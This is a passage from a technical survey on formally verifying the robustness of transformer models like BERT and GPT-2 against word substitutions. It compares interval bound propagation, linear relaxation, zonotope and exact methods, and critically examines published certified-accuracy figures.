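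A long text can tighten the bounds if the attacker may change only a few words. Suppose one score out of 100 lies in [−1, 1], the rest are fixed at 0, and all values are 10. The interval for the output is [9.77, 10.23]. With only two tokens, one of which has a varying score, it would be [5.4, 14.6]. The advantage disappears for a position whose own word changes, because its query varies and so do all of its scores. It also disappears if the attacker may replace every word, as in the experiments of Jia and colleagues.

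Longer inputs weaken the guarantee for attention heads that rely on a single token. Suppose one token's score is certain to be at least 5 higher than every other score. Among 10 tokens, it is guaranteed at least 94% of the attention. Among 512 tokens, the guarantee falls to 23%, because the small weights on the other 511 tokens can add up to most of the attention. Restoring the 94% guarantee would require a lead of about 9, which is hard to prove when the score intervals are wide.

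Altering one word in a long text is a favourable case only in the first layer. Every position attends to that word, so after one layer every vector has an interval, including those of words that the attacker cannot touch. In the second layer, all queries, keys and values therefore vary. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in the second layer of BERT-tiny, which has two layers, again with small changes to all the embeddings. IBP could prove that the top token stays the same in only 3.8% of cases. Attacks left the top token unchanged in 95.0% of cases, which is the upper limit on what could be proved, so most of IBP's failures probably come from loose bounds, not from unstable attention. Zhang and colleagues' constrained method reached 92.5%, but this figure is not a strict proof, because beyond the first layer the method relies on a sampled error estimate with a safety factor.

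## How fast interval bounds widen with depth, and what training recovers

Each of BERT-base's 12 layers starts from the box the previous layer produced, so the looseness added by attention and layer normalisation compounds. If the widening is exponential, as Zhao and colleagues claim, the total is very sensitive to the factor per step. The table gives the total widening after 12 steps (one per layer) and after 24 (one per half-layer).

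| Factor per step | After 12 steps | After 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 8.9 | 79 |
| √2 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 22 | about 10¹⁶ | about 10³² |

A factor of 2 would ruin almost any certificate.

### Where the growth comes from

For a single affine layer, the IBP radius |W|r is exact for each output. The bounds start to loosen when a second layer follows. Suppose two layers have matrices W₁ and W₂, and every ReLU between them receives a positive input, which it passes on unchanged. The true radius after both layers is |W₂W₁|r, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. Each entry of W₂W₁ sums the contributions of all paths from one input to one output, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP sums their absolute values instead, which prevents any cancellation.

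Repeated rotation by 45 degrees shows how quickly the bounds widen. Each rotation turns the point (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). If both coordinates start between −1 and 1, each output has a radius of 2/√2 = √2. These bounds are exact for one rotation, because the tilted square does reach that far. But IBP then replaces the tilted square with an upright square that encloses it and has twice the area, and applies the next rotation to that. After eight rotations the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide. After 24 rotations the box is 4,096 times as wide.

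Bounds can widen much faster in wide layers. Take a random 768 × 768 matrix whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/768. It roughly preserves the length of a typical vector. Its entries have an average absolute value of about 0.029, and the radius rule adds up 768 of them, so a box with the same radius in every coordinate becomes about 22 times as wide. This bound is tight for one layer, since an attacker who controls all 768 coordinates can match them to the signs of one row. But the product of 12 such matrices behaves much like a single one, so the true radius after 12 layers is still about 22 times the original, while IBP's is about 10¹⁶ times.

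The factor of 22 assumes random weights, so it is not an estimate for BERT, whose factor has to be measured on the trained network. Training may align the signs of many paths, and GELU narrows intervals of very negative numbers.

One source of growth in BERT doesn't depend on the weights. When layer normalisation subtracts the mean, the affine rule nearly doubles the average radius. A second subtraction doesn't change the values, because their mean is already zero, but IBP nearly doubles the average radius again. If BERT did nothing but subtract the mean 24 times, the box would end up about 16 million times as wide as it started, although the true ranges would at most double. Training can counteract this growth by learning a smaller scale for the coordinates with the widest intervals. A careful implementation can also avoid subtracting the mean from numbers that are already centred.

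The growth also cannot stay exponential if the verifier enforces the limit of 27.7 on the size of a normalised coordinate. A radius of 0.01 that doubles in every half-layer reaches this limit about halfway through BERT. The intervals then stop growing, but they are already too wide to be useful.

### The run on BERT

Zhao and colleagues tested IBP on BERT and on a shallow convolutional network. They measured certified accuracy on IMDB and Yelp reviews, letting the attacker replace any number of words from the substitution sets of Jia and colleagues. The convolutional network reached 83.81% on Yelp and 68.60% on IMDB. For IBP-BERT, they report "N.A." on both datasets and explain that the interval bound grows exponentially with depth until it is too loose to use.

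This is evidence that people who wanted a working baseline could not get one. It does not confirm the explanation, because neither the table nor the explanation gives any interval widths. Showing exponential growth would require the widths after each layer. Attributing that growth to IBP would also require an estimate of the true ranges, because they can grow too if the network is sensitive enough.

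"N.A." is also an odd way to report loose bounds, because valid bounds that are too wide to prove anything give a certified accuracy of 0%. The missing number might instead mean that training diverged, memory ran out or the bounds overflowed. 32-bit floating-point numbers overflow at about 3 × 10³⁸, and a few divisions by a near-zero standard deviation could help the bounds grow that large. Each of these failures would need a different fix. The result may also depend on the rules used to bound GELU, softmax and layer normalisation, since crude rules give much looser bounds than careful ones.

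Training also affects how much can be certified. In the same study, an attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT from more than 92% to 5.68% on IMDB, and to 50.09% on Yelp. Even a perfect verifier could not have certified accuracy above what remained after the attack. If IBP certifies nothing on an ordinary BERT, then on IMDB nearly all of that failure comes from the model rather than the bounds. Measuring how much certified accuracy is lost to loose bounds requires a BERT trained with IBP.

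### Three points that interval bounds cannot fully certify

A proof that no network has tight interval bounds could settle the matter without an experiment, and *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) seems to come close. The proof uses a dataset of three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could in principle be correct up to a distance of 1 around each point. Mirman and colleagues prove that no feed-forward ReLU network, of any size or shape, lets interval arithmetic certify every radius below 1 around all three points.

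A small network that classifies the points correctly shows what goes wrong:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so its true behaviour is perfect. For x between −0.6 and 0.6, however, both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 0.6, and the lower bound is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. That bound would require x to be 0.6 and −0.6 at once. Around the middle point, IBP can certify this network only for radii below 0.5.

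The proof shows that every other ReLU network has some version of this problem. Suppose a network could be certified for all radii below 1. Its output is continuous, positive just inside −1 and 1, and negative just outside, so it must be zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network maps two different inputs to the same output, some interval strictly between those inputs has bounds that include that output. Some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) therefore has bounds that include zero. A radius slightly below 1 covers this interval, so its bounds include zero too, and the certificate fails.

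The central lemma follows from how networks map different values to the same output. In the example, the two ReLU terms are 1 and 0 when x is 1, and 0 and 1 when x is −1. Both pairs add up to 1, so the output is zero in each case. The box for a smaller interval around 0 contains the pair (0.5, 0.5), which also adds up to 1. Mirman and colleagues extend this argument step by step to every network built from additions, multiplications by constants and ReLUs.

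The result depends heavily on the words "every radius below 1". A different network with only two ReLUs can be certified up to a radius of 0.9:

f(x) = 1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 ReLU(−x − 0.9).

Between −0.9 and 0.9 both ReLU terms are zero, so the output interval is exactly 1. Between 1.1 and 2.9, and between −2.9 and −1.1, the output lies between −19 and −1. The same construction works for a radius of 0.99 if the factor 10 becomes 100. The theorem rules out radii just below 1, and the construction needs steeper slopes as the radius approaches 1.

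This also reconciles the theorem with more positive results. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved what Mirman and colleagues describe as an interval version of the universal approximation theorem, the classical result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. They showed that for any such function, there is a network whose interval bounds approximate the function's true ranges. Later work obtained such networks with only two hidden layers. But an approximation may leave a small error, and where the target function crosses zero, any error prevents a complete certificate. The networks also aren't necessarily easy to find, since the later work showed that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

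For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit that doesn't require complete certification. They place points 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. For any radius α up to 1, interval bounds cannot certify any such network at that radius for 2/α + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up). The limit is nine points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for 0.1. Every change of direction in the output needs weights of opposing signs, and interval arithmetic adds up their magnitudes. Ordinary networks with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly, so the limit comes from the interval bounds. The theorem does not cover deeper networks such as BERT.

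Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of image classifiers. In 2021, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The three-point theorem is too narrow to explain that gap, because it concerns certification at every radius up to the midpoint between two examples, and benchmarks require it at only one fixed radius. Certificates for word substitutions don't require complete coverage either.

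The theorem also doesn't apply to GELU. Mirman and colleagues note that their proofs extend to bounded activations that never decrease, but not to non-monotonic ones such as the absolute value. If the absolute value is treated as a single operation, 1 − |x| has exact interval bounds and passes the three-point test completely. A single GELU can also pass. It takes the value −0.1 twice, once while falling and once while rising. The input can be shifted and scaled so that these two points land at −1 and 1, which makes −0.1 minus the GELU positive exactly between them. The exact interval rule for GELU then certifies all three points at every radius below 1. Non-monotonicity, which supposedly made interval bounds impossible for BERT, therefore removes the obstacle in this small case. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with non-monotonic activations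 made networks neither easier to train nor easier to certify.

### How training narrows the bounds

Theory leaves room for networks with useful interval bounds, and training has to find them. Two networks can give the same answers and have very different bounds. Suppose, as an illustration, that n is 1 if the word "not" comes before an adjective and 0 otherwise, and that g measures how favourable the adjective is, from 0 for "bad" to 1 for "good". A sentiment score should equal g without "not" and 1 − g with it. Both of these networks compute that score:

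A = n + g − 2 ReLU(n + g − 1),

B = ReLU(g − n) + ReLU(n − g).

In the phrase "not good", suppose substitutes for "good" can lower g to 0.7. The true score then lies between 0 and 0.3, so the phrase is negative at a threshold of 0.5. In network A, n + g lies between 1.7 and 2 and the ReLU between 0.7 and 1, so the score interval is [−0.3, 0.6]. Its upper end is above the threshold, so it does not certify the phrase as negative. In network B, the first ReLU is zero and the second lies between 0 and 0.3, so the score interval is exact and certifies the phrase.

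Ordinary training does not favour B over A, because the two networks have the same loss on every text. IBP training favours B, because it penalises the worst-case loss computed from the bounds, which is higher for A.

Researchers have also tried to act on the hidden layers directly. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) adds the squared width of every layer's box to the IBP loss:

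Σₖ ‖uₖ − ℓₖ‖²,

where ℓₖ and uₖ are the bounds after layer k. With the usual loss, the worst-case term looks only at the bounds of the final layer. With the extra terms, each hidden layer gets its own signal to keep its box small, which should matter most early in training. The paper reports that experiments support this expectation.

### Why the bounds explode at the start

IBP training can only improve bounds that are not already extremely large when it begins. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) attributes much of this difficulty to the initial weights. Standard initialization schemes choose random weights that keep the variance of signals roughly constant across layers. This stabilizes ordinary training but generally makes the interval bounds explode.

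In a ReLU network, the random initial weights of a layer with n inputs usually have variance 2/n, because ReLU removes about half of the signal. At a width of 768, the radius rule then widens a box by a factor of about 31. ReLU roughly halves that, so each layer widens the box by a factor of about 16. After six layers, the box is almost 15 million times as wide.

Keeping the radius constant instead would require initial weights about 16 times smaller, but the ordinary signal would then shrink by a factor of 16 in each layer. Because smaller weights shrink the signal and the box together, they don't improve the ratio between the two, which decides whether a prediction can be certified. They do keep the worst-case loss manageable, so that training can start to change the weights in more useful ways. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos,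 2026) reports that the 2021 work combined its special initialisation with a regulariser and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals during training. This gave better results with shorter schedules. The original method of Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of epochs to bring the permitted change up to its full size.

BERT is a bad fit for this remedy for two reasons, neither related to GELU or the tokeniser. A fresh initialisation would discard the pretrained weights, which are the reason for using BERT, and fine-tuning normally takes only a few epochs. IBP training of BERT therefore has to start either from weights chosen without regard to interval bounds or with a new pretraining run that takes much more compute.

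### What tightness costs in accuracy

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) introduces propagation tightness, which is the width of an output's exact range divided by the width that IBP computes layer by layer. Tightness is 1 when the intervals are exact and near 0 when they are almost useless. It is 1/4,096 for 24 rotations, 1/3 for network A on "not good", and 1 for network B on the same input.

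A network's intervals are exact on every box if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign, because nothing can then cancel. But such a network can only move its score in one direction as an input rises, so it could not rate "good" above "bad" and also "not bad" above "not good". Network B does both because its two ReLUs switch off different paths, but its bounds are loose when the context is uncertain. If n and g both range from 0 to 1, its interval is [0, 2], twice as wide as the true range. A model that has to keep its bounds tight while many words change at once will tend to lose such interactions, which sentiment often depends on.

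According to Melis and colleagues, training raises propagation tightness only when it uses IBP, and too much regularisation worsens the balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. Surprisingly, training on tighter bounds, such as linear relaxations, has consistently produced worse networks than training on plain intervals. One explanation they cite is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) also reports that IBP can outperform methods with more complicated relaxations. A method whose bounds are loose at the start of training may therefore still be a good one to train with.

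IBP training lowers language models' accuracy on unchanged text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares ordinary and IBP training on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, where a model sorts questions into ten topics. It tests a convolutional network and a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions. The table gives their accuracy on unchanged text in per cent.

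| Task and model | Ordinary training | IBP training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 89.7 | 81.7 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.6 | 63.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 54.3 |

The BiLSTM loses more accuracy than the CNN on both tasks, including 20 percentage points on Yahoo! Answers. A recurrent network applies its update once per word, so its bounds pass through many more steps than those of a shallow CNN. The pattern suggests that longer chains of operations reduce accuracy more, although the two models also differ in other ways.

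### Certified training in 2026

The leading methods for image classifiers try to reduce this drawback by using IBP less strictly. SABR looks for an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it instead of the whole permitted region. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss from an attack and the loss from the interval bounds.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, keeps the interval loss but replaces the attack loss with one based on a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture and is first trained on adversarial examples. The new network then learns to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the unchanged one. In a common set-up, learning from the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than learning from its internal features. The experiments cover ReLU networks.

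Kaulen and colleagues doubt that the field has advanced as much as such comparisons suggest. Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and authors usually publish results for only one combination. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search for each method and kept every setting that no other setting beat on both measures. They found that many published results were poorly tuned. When every method had the same search budget, the gains of recent years looked much smaller, especially when the attacker could make larger changes. No method was best throughout, though SABR was generally better at high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP at stronger certificates. Certified networks still performed far worse than conventional networks on unchanged images.

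All the leading methods that they describe rely on IBP, so interval bounds remain the best known basis for certified training even though they are loose. This is only partly encouraging for BERT, because these methods leave the proof to a complete verifier, which splits the problem into smaller cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues note that such verifiers often cannot solve hard cases within reasonable computing budgets. Plain IBP might still prove very little about a BERT trained with SABR, so certifying it would require a complete verifier to handle a far larger network.

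### Growth bound matrices

Another way to restrain growth is to limit how strongly each output can react to each input. Bouri and Saoud do this with a growth bound matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input j anywhere in the permitted region. If input j changes by δⱼ, then output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

Training adds the sum of the entries of M to the loss. Training a bidirectional LSTM this way took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with almost five minutes for IBP training. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrices for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a state space model.

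The approach's bounds also widen with depth. The simplest way to bound a stack of layers is to multiply their matrices, and since all the entries are positive or zero, opposing paths again fail to cancel. For affine layers, M is |W|, so the product is the same one that makes IBP's radius grow. For the LSTM, the derivation covers only a single cell's update for one word, not the whole sentence.

Bouri and colleagues extend the idea in S-GBT, which they derive for LSTMs and convolutional networks. A second table of bounds, T, limits how quickly the slopes themselves can change, and the bound on the output becomes

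Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

The first sum in the S-GBT bound is already a valid bound on its own, because M limits the slope everywhere. The second sum is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound, although the paper presents the result as giving tighter certificates. A second-order term would help if the first sum used the slope at the original text, which is often much smaller than the largest slope anywhere. Any benefit of S-GBT in its present form must come from training making the network smoother.

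Bouri and Saoud report a headline "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, and Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. Both figures match accuracies under PSO, an attack that searches for damaging combinations of substitutes, so they are upper limits on robustness, not certified accuracies.

The 90.7% also counts only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%. Multiplying the two gives about 57% of all texts. Bouri and Saoud report 67.3% for growth bound matrices, apparently measured on randomly chosen texts, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. If so, the apparent gain of 23.4 points is a loss of about 10.

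Bouri and Saoud also report a result with BERT. Under TextFooler, a common word-substitution attack, accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews was 90.6% with their method, compared with 10.3% for an ordinary BERT. But their method uses BERT as the embedding layer for an LSTM or a convolutional network, and the growth bounds start after BERT's twelfth layer. The growth bound matrices therefore limit how much the small network's output can change when BERT's output changes, but not how much one replaced word can change BERT's output, which would require a bound through all 12 layers.

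## How far tighter bound propagation reaches

Linear relaxation, which bounds each value between two linear functions, gives a tighter bound than IBP on the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −0.6 and 0.6, IBP's lower bound on the output is −0.2, although the true minimum is 0.4.

On that interval, ReLU(x) never exceeds the line (x + 0.6)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (−x + 0.6)/2. Subtracting both lines from 1 gives

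1 − (x + 0.6)/2 − (−x + 0.6)/2 = 0.4.

The x cancels, and the bound is exact. The same steps work for every radius below 1 around the middle point, and both ReLUs are already linear around −2 and 2. Linear relaxation therefore certifies all three points completely. Mirman and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic cannot do this for any ReLU network.

### Substituting backwards from the output

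Shi and colleagues brought this method to transformers in 2020, starting from CROWN, a 2018 verifier for feed-forward networks. CROWN first writes the margin as a linear function of the last layer's values. It then replaces each of those values with a linear function of the previous layer's values, and repeats this until the margin is a linear function of the input.

The replacement is exact at an affine layer. At an activation function, CROWN uses the lower line where the value has a positive coefficient and the upper line where it has a negative one, because this gives the lowest margin. The lines need to hold only over the interval that the activation's input can reach. To find that interval, the verifier runs the same backward procedure for every hidden value, starting with the first layer.

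The result is a guarantee that the margin is at least a·x + b for every allowed embedding x. If the attacker may move one embedding x₀ by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, then

margin ≥ a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. If the attacker may instead move each coordinate by up to ε, ‖a‖ becomes the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. The prediction is safe if the right-hand side is positive. A binary search then finds the largest ε with a proof, called the certified radius.

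Backward substitution loses no precision through affine layers, because the verifier multiplies their matrices with the signs intact, so opposing paths can cancel. After 24 rotations by 45 degrees, IBP's box is 4,096 times as wide as the exact range, which backward substitution recovers.

### Planes for products, lines for softmax

Attention also multiplies pairs of varying values, as gates do. Of the planes that bound such a product, Shi and colleagues use one from below and one from above:

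ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ ≤ xy ≤ uᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓuᵧ.

They prove that no other lower plane leaves less volume between itself and xy over the box, and likewise for the upper plane. A second plane does equally well on each side, and they use the first. They compute both planes directly from the endpoints. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for its planes by gradient descent, which would be slow for the many products in attention.

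A plane that is best on average can still be poor for a particular network. Suppose a token attends to itself and x and y are the same number between −1 and 1, so xy = x² lies between 0 and 1. The upper plane becomes x − x + 1 = 1, which equals the true maximum. The lower plane becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1. IBP gives a lower bound of −1, which is tighter than the single plane's bound here.

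For softmax, Shi and colleagues chain together bounds for the exponential, the sum, the reciprocal and another product. The exponential curves upwards, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. The tangent must stay positive because the exponentials end up in a denominator. A tangent at the point d is positive over the whole score interval only if d is less than ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the interval's lower end. For a score between −1 and 1, the tangent at the midpoint already reaches zero at the left end, so the verifier has to move d slightly to the left. The wider the score interval, the further d moves from the midpoint and the worse the tangent fits the exponential on the right-hand side of the interval. Wei and colleagues instead use convex bounds that treat softmax as a single function.

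### A forward pass through attention

A purely backward method takes a lot of computation because the output of attention at each position depends on every input position. With n tokens and m steps in the network, the verifier has to compute on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices.

Shi and colleagues therefore switch from backward to forward propagation inside attention. They keep linear bounds on the queries, keys and values as functions of only the altered embeddings, and propagate these bounds through the scores, softmax and weighted average. A later backward pass that reaches the attention output can then go directly to the input. This cuts the number of matrices to about m²n.

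Forward propagation alone gives looser bounds. Once the upper and lower lines for a value have different slopes, each affine layer multiplies the difference by |W|, as in IBP. The table compares the three options on small models whose hidden sizes Shi and colleagues cut by 75% so that the backward method could finish. It gives the average certified Euclidean radius for one altered word and the time in seconds.

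| Method | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 / 12.4 | 0.366 / 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 / 140.4 | 0.439 / 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.946 / 26.0 | 0.439 / 24.3 |

The combined method is five to seven times as fast as the backward one, and its bounds are almost as tight. But the speedup depends on the attacker changing few words. For BERT-base and a text of 128 tokens, the lower and upper coefficients after one layer take up about 0.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision if one token may change, and about 77 gigabytes if all 128 may.

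### Certified radii by number of layers

For their main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two and three layers, four attention heads, ReLU activations and layer normalisation without the division. For each model, they took 10 correctly classified sentences of at most 32 tokens and altered one position at a time. The table gives the average certified radius over all positions. The last column is the average Euclidean distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the prediction.

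| Model | IBP | Linear, per coordinate | Linear, Euclidean | Nearest damaging word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.043 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.013 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.024 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.014 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

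IBP encloses the Euclidean ball in a box and then certifies the box, so it gets the same radius for both kinds of distance and has only one column. The per-coordinate column is the fairer comparison because the permitted region there is already a box. Linear relaxation certifies a radius about 135 times as large as IBP's with one layer, and 8 to 21 million times as large with three.

These figures are better evidence for exponential loosening than the missing result of Zhao and colleagues. Each added layer divides IBP's radius by 300 to 1,400, but divides the Euclidean radius from linear relaxation by only 1.4 to 3.2. The figures come from three depths and from models without IBP training, so they are weak evidence of what a transformer trained to tighten its bounds could reach.

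Linear relaxation still certifies smaller radii as models get deeper. If each further layer halved the radius, the three-layer Yelp model's 0.072 would shrink to about 0.00014 at 12 layers. This extrapolates from very few points, and a model with standard layer normalisation would start from a much smaller radius.

With three layers, the certified radius is on average 7% (Yelp) or 29% (SST) of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap, because the search tried only real words, and a point between words could change the prediction at a shorter distance.

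Shi and colleagues also let two positions change at once, in sentences of at most 16 tokens. On Yelp, their method's average Euclidean radius was 0.290 with one layer and 0.035 with three. On SST, it was 0.229 with one layer and 0.083 with three. IBP's radius with three layers was again below 10⁻⁹.

Another of their tests suggests that the radii reflect how much each word matters to the model. In each of 100 SST sentences, they used a one-layer model to pick the words with the smallest and largest radii relative to the size of their embeddings. SST has human sentiment labels from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. The words with the smallest radii were 0.57 from neutral on average, compared with 0.01 for those with the largest. Picking words by gradient size gave a weaker contrast, 0.47 against 0.40.

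### Better planes, and splitting

Later work mostly tries to lose less precision when bounding products. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* uses both available lower planes for a product. When x and y are the same number between −1 and 1, these planes are −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Their maximum is 2|x| − 1, which never falls below −1, whereas either plane alone can fall to −3.

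The larger of two planes is not itself a plane, and keeping both would double the number of cases at every product. The paper's tool, BuFFeT, writes the maximum with a ReLU:

max(A, B) = A + ReLU(B − A).

Existing methods for bounding ReLU then turn this back into a plane. Where B − A can have either sign, any line λ(B − A) with λ between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, which gives the bound (1 − λ)A + λB, a weighted average of the two planes. GenBaB tunes the same family of bounds for LSTM gates. One version of BuFFeT picks the planes by a fixed rule, while the other searches for good values with a standard optimiser and stops as soon as the proof succeeds.

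BuFFeT's evaluation covers 10 models, including TinyBERT (a compressed BERT), with 140 verification tasks each. BuFFeT was more precise than the method of Shi and colleagues on most tasks, but it took longer.

GenBaB also splits intervals when the bounds are too loose. In the example with x², splitting at zero gives one half where both factors are negative and one where both are positive. If the verifier also updates the interval for y, interval arithmetic gives the exact range from 0 to 1. But each split can double the work. BERT-base computes about 1.6 million products just for the attention scores of a 13-token sentence, and splitting only 40 of them in every combination would create about 10¹² cases.

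An efficient exact method for each attention head is also unlikely, because Ataei's hardness result applies when the query varies, as it does in every layer after the first.

### Exact answers for a modified transformer

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) replaces softmax with sparsemax to get exact answers. Sparsemax also returns weights that sum to 1, but it is piecewise linear and can give a token a weight of exactly zero. For two tokens with scores t and 0, the first weight is (t + 1)/2 when t lies between −1 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. The paper also uses ReLU and leaves the division out of layer normalisation.

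Liao and colleagues then write the whole network as an optimisation problem with some variables that can only be 0 or 1. Solving it gives the exact smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Tight intervals still help, because they let the solver fix many of the variables in advance. For sparsemax outputs, these intervals were usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1. The method also searches outwards from the original input in thin shells, since damaging changes tend to lie close to it. Together, the two shortcuts made the solver about ten times as fast.

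The task was to predict from recent driving data whether a car was about to leave its lane, so the inputs were short time series, not text. Sparsemax transformers tended to be less robust than feed-forward networks of similar size, although they were generally more accurate. A reliable comparison of robustness requires an exact method, because an inexact verifier might certify a smaller radius for a transformer only because it handles attention badly.

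The approach would not scale to BERT. Sorting the scores for a sparsemax over 13 tokens takes 169 binary variables, and finding which tokens keep a positive weight takes 13 more. Across 13 positions and 144 attention heads, that comes to about 340,000 binary variables before counting any for activation functions, and solving time can grow exponentially with their number. A pretrained BERT also uses softmax, so a result for a sparsemax version would apply to a different network.

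### Sets that keep the products

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each varying between −1 and 1. Two values that depend on the same word share symbols, so x − x is exactly zero, as it is with linear bounds. The 2021 verifier by Bonaert and colleagues uses multi-norm zonotopes, which can also constrain a group of symbols to a Euclidean ball. Liao and colleagues report that this verifier saves time by reducing the number of symbols.

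Ordinary zonotopes must still approximate products. Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, in which the symbols can be multiplied together. If a query and a key are linear in the symbols, their score can then be represented exactly as a quadratic. For example, if x is the symbol α, then x² is α², which the method bounds between 0 and 1.

To prove that a token keeps the highest score, Zhang and colleagues subtract its score from a rival's, which gives another quadratic in the symbols. They find the worst case of each term separately and add these up. If the total is negative, the rival's score is always lower. Softmax can be ignored because it preserves the order of the scores.

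This works well in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the method came within 3 percentage points of the limit set by attacks. That result covers 480 cases, one for each of 12 heads at each of the 8 token positions in 5 texts. The method also distinguished between two heads that earlier research had described as attending to repeated names. In tests on 60 sentences with a repeated name, it certified one head in all 60 and the other in only 1, for changes of up to 0.0005. Part of that difference arose because the second head attended to the repeated name in only 36 of the unaltered sentences.

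Linear relaxation proved 43.5% of the 480 cases, while intervals proved 52.3%. It bounds each of the 64 products in a score with its own plane, and the 64 errors add up. The interval method that Zhang and colleagues ran first merges the query and key matrices into one, so terms of opposite sign cancel before it takes absolute values. Plain IBP computes intervals for queries and keys separately, so it would not have had this advantage.

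### What happens after the first layer

The number of terms grows multiplicatively when two polynomials are multiplied, so the method has to merge the surplus terms into plain intervals. In a four-layer toy transformer with changes of up to 0.005, layer-by-layer propagation certified the top token in 12.5% of cases at the third layer and in none at the fourth. In GPT-2 small, it already certified no cases at the second layer.

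Zhang and colleagues get further by approximating all the earlier layers with one linear function around the original text, plus an allowance for the approximation error. For a proof, the allowance must cover the largest error anywhere in the permitted region, but they estimate that error from 30 sampled points, add a correction for variation between the points and apply a safety factor.

An early version of the GPT-2 experiment multiplied one such sampled estimate by 1.5, and an attack changed two predictions that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor to 2. With that factor, attacks on BERT-tiny and GPT-2 broke none of the certificates for final predictions in 450 combinations of text and radius. A factor chosen to remove the known failures does not rule out others, so these results are at best strong statistical evidence.

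They derive a strict upper limit on the error, but on the toy model it was about 75 to 2,000 times the sampled estimate. They take this comparison as support for the estimate, but it gives less support than they suggest, because an estimate that is too small could also fall far below such a loose limit.

Some published rates are also hard to reconcile with sound certificates. At the toy model's fourth layer, the method certified the top token in 85.0% of cases, but the top token survived the attacks in only 80.0%. In GPT-2's first layer, with changes of up to 0.005, the method certified that a chosen token keeps at least a fifth of the attention in 85.4% of cases, but this remained true under attack in only 44.8%. If both figures cover the same 480 cases, at least 195 certificates are false. The first-layer results for the top token don't have this problem, since the certified rates are below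 the rates at which it survived the attacks.

For BERT-tiny's final prediction, the method certified 95 of 100 texts against changes of up to 0.002, and attacks changed the prediction for 2. For the next word predicted by GPT-2 small, it certified 20 of 50 texts, while attacks failed to change the prediction for 45. Much of that gap comes from a crude bound on the roughly 50,000 words outside the 20 most likely. On GPT-2 medium, the largest model at 355 million parameters, the method certified the top token in the second layer in 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed to change it in 90.9%. Each text took about 45 minutes.

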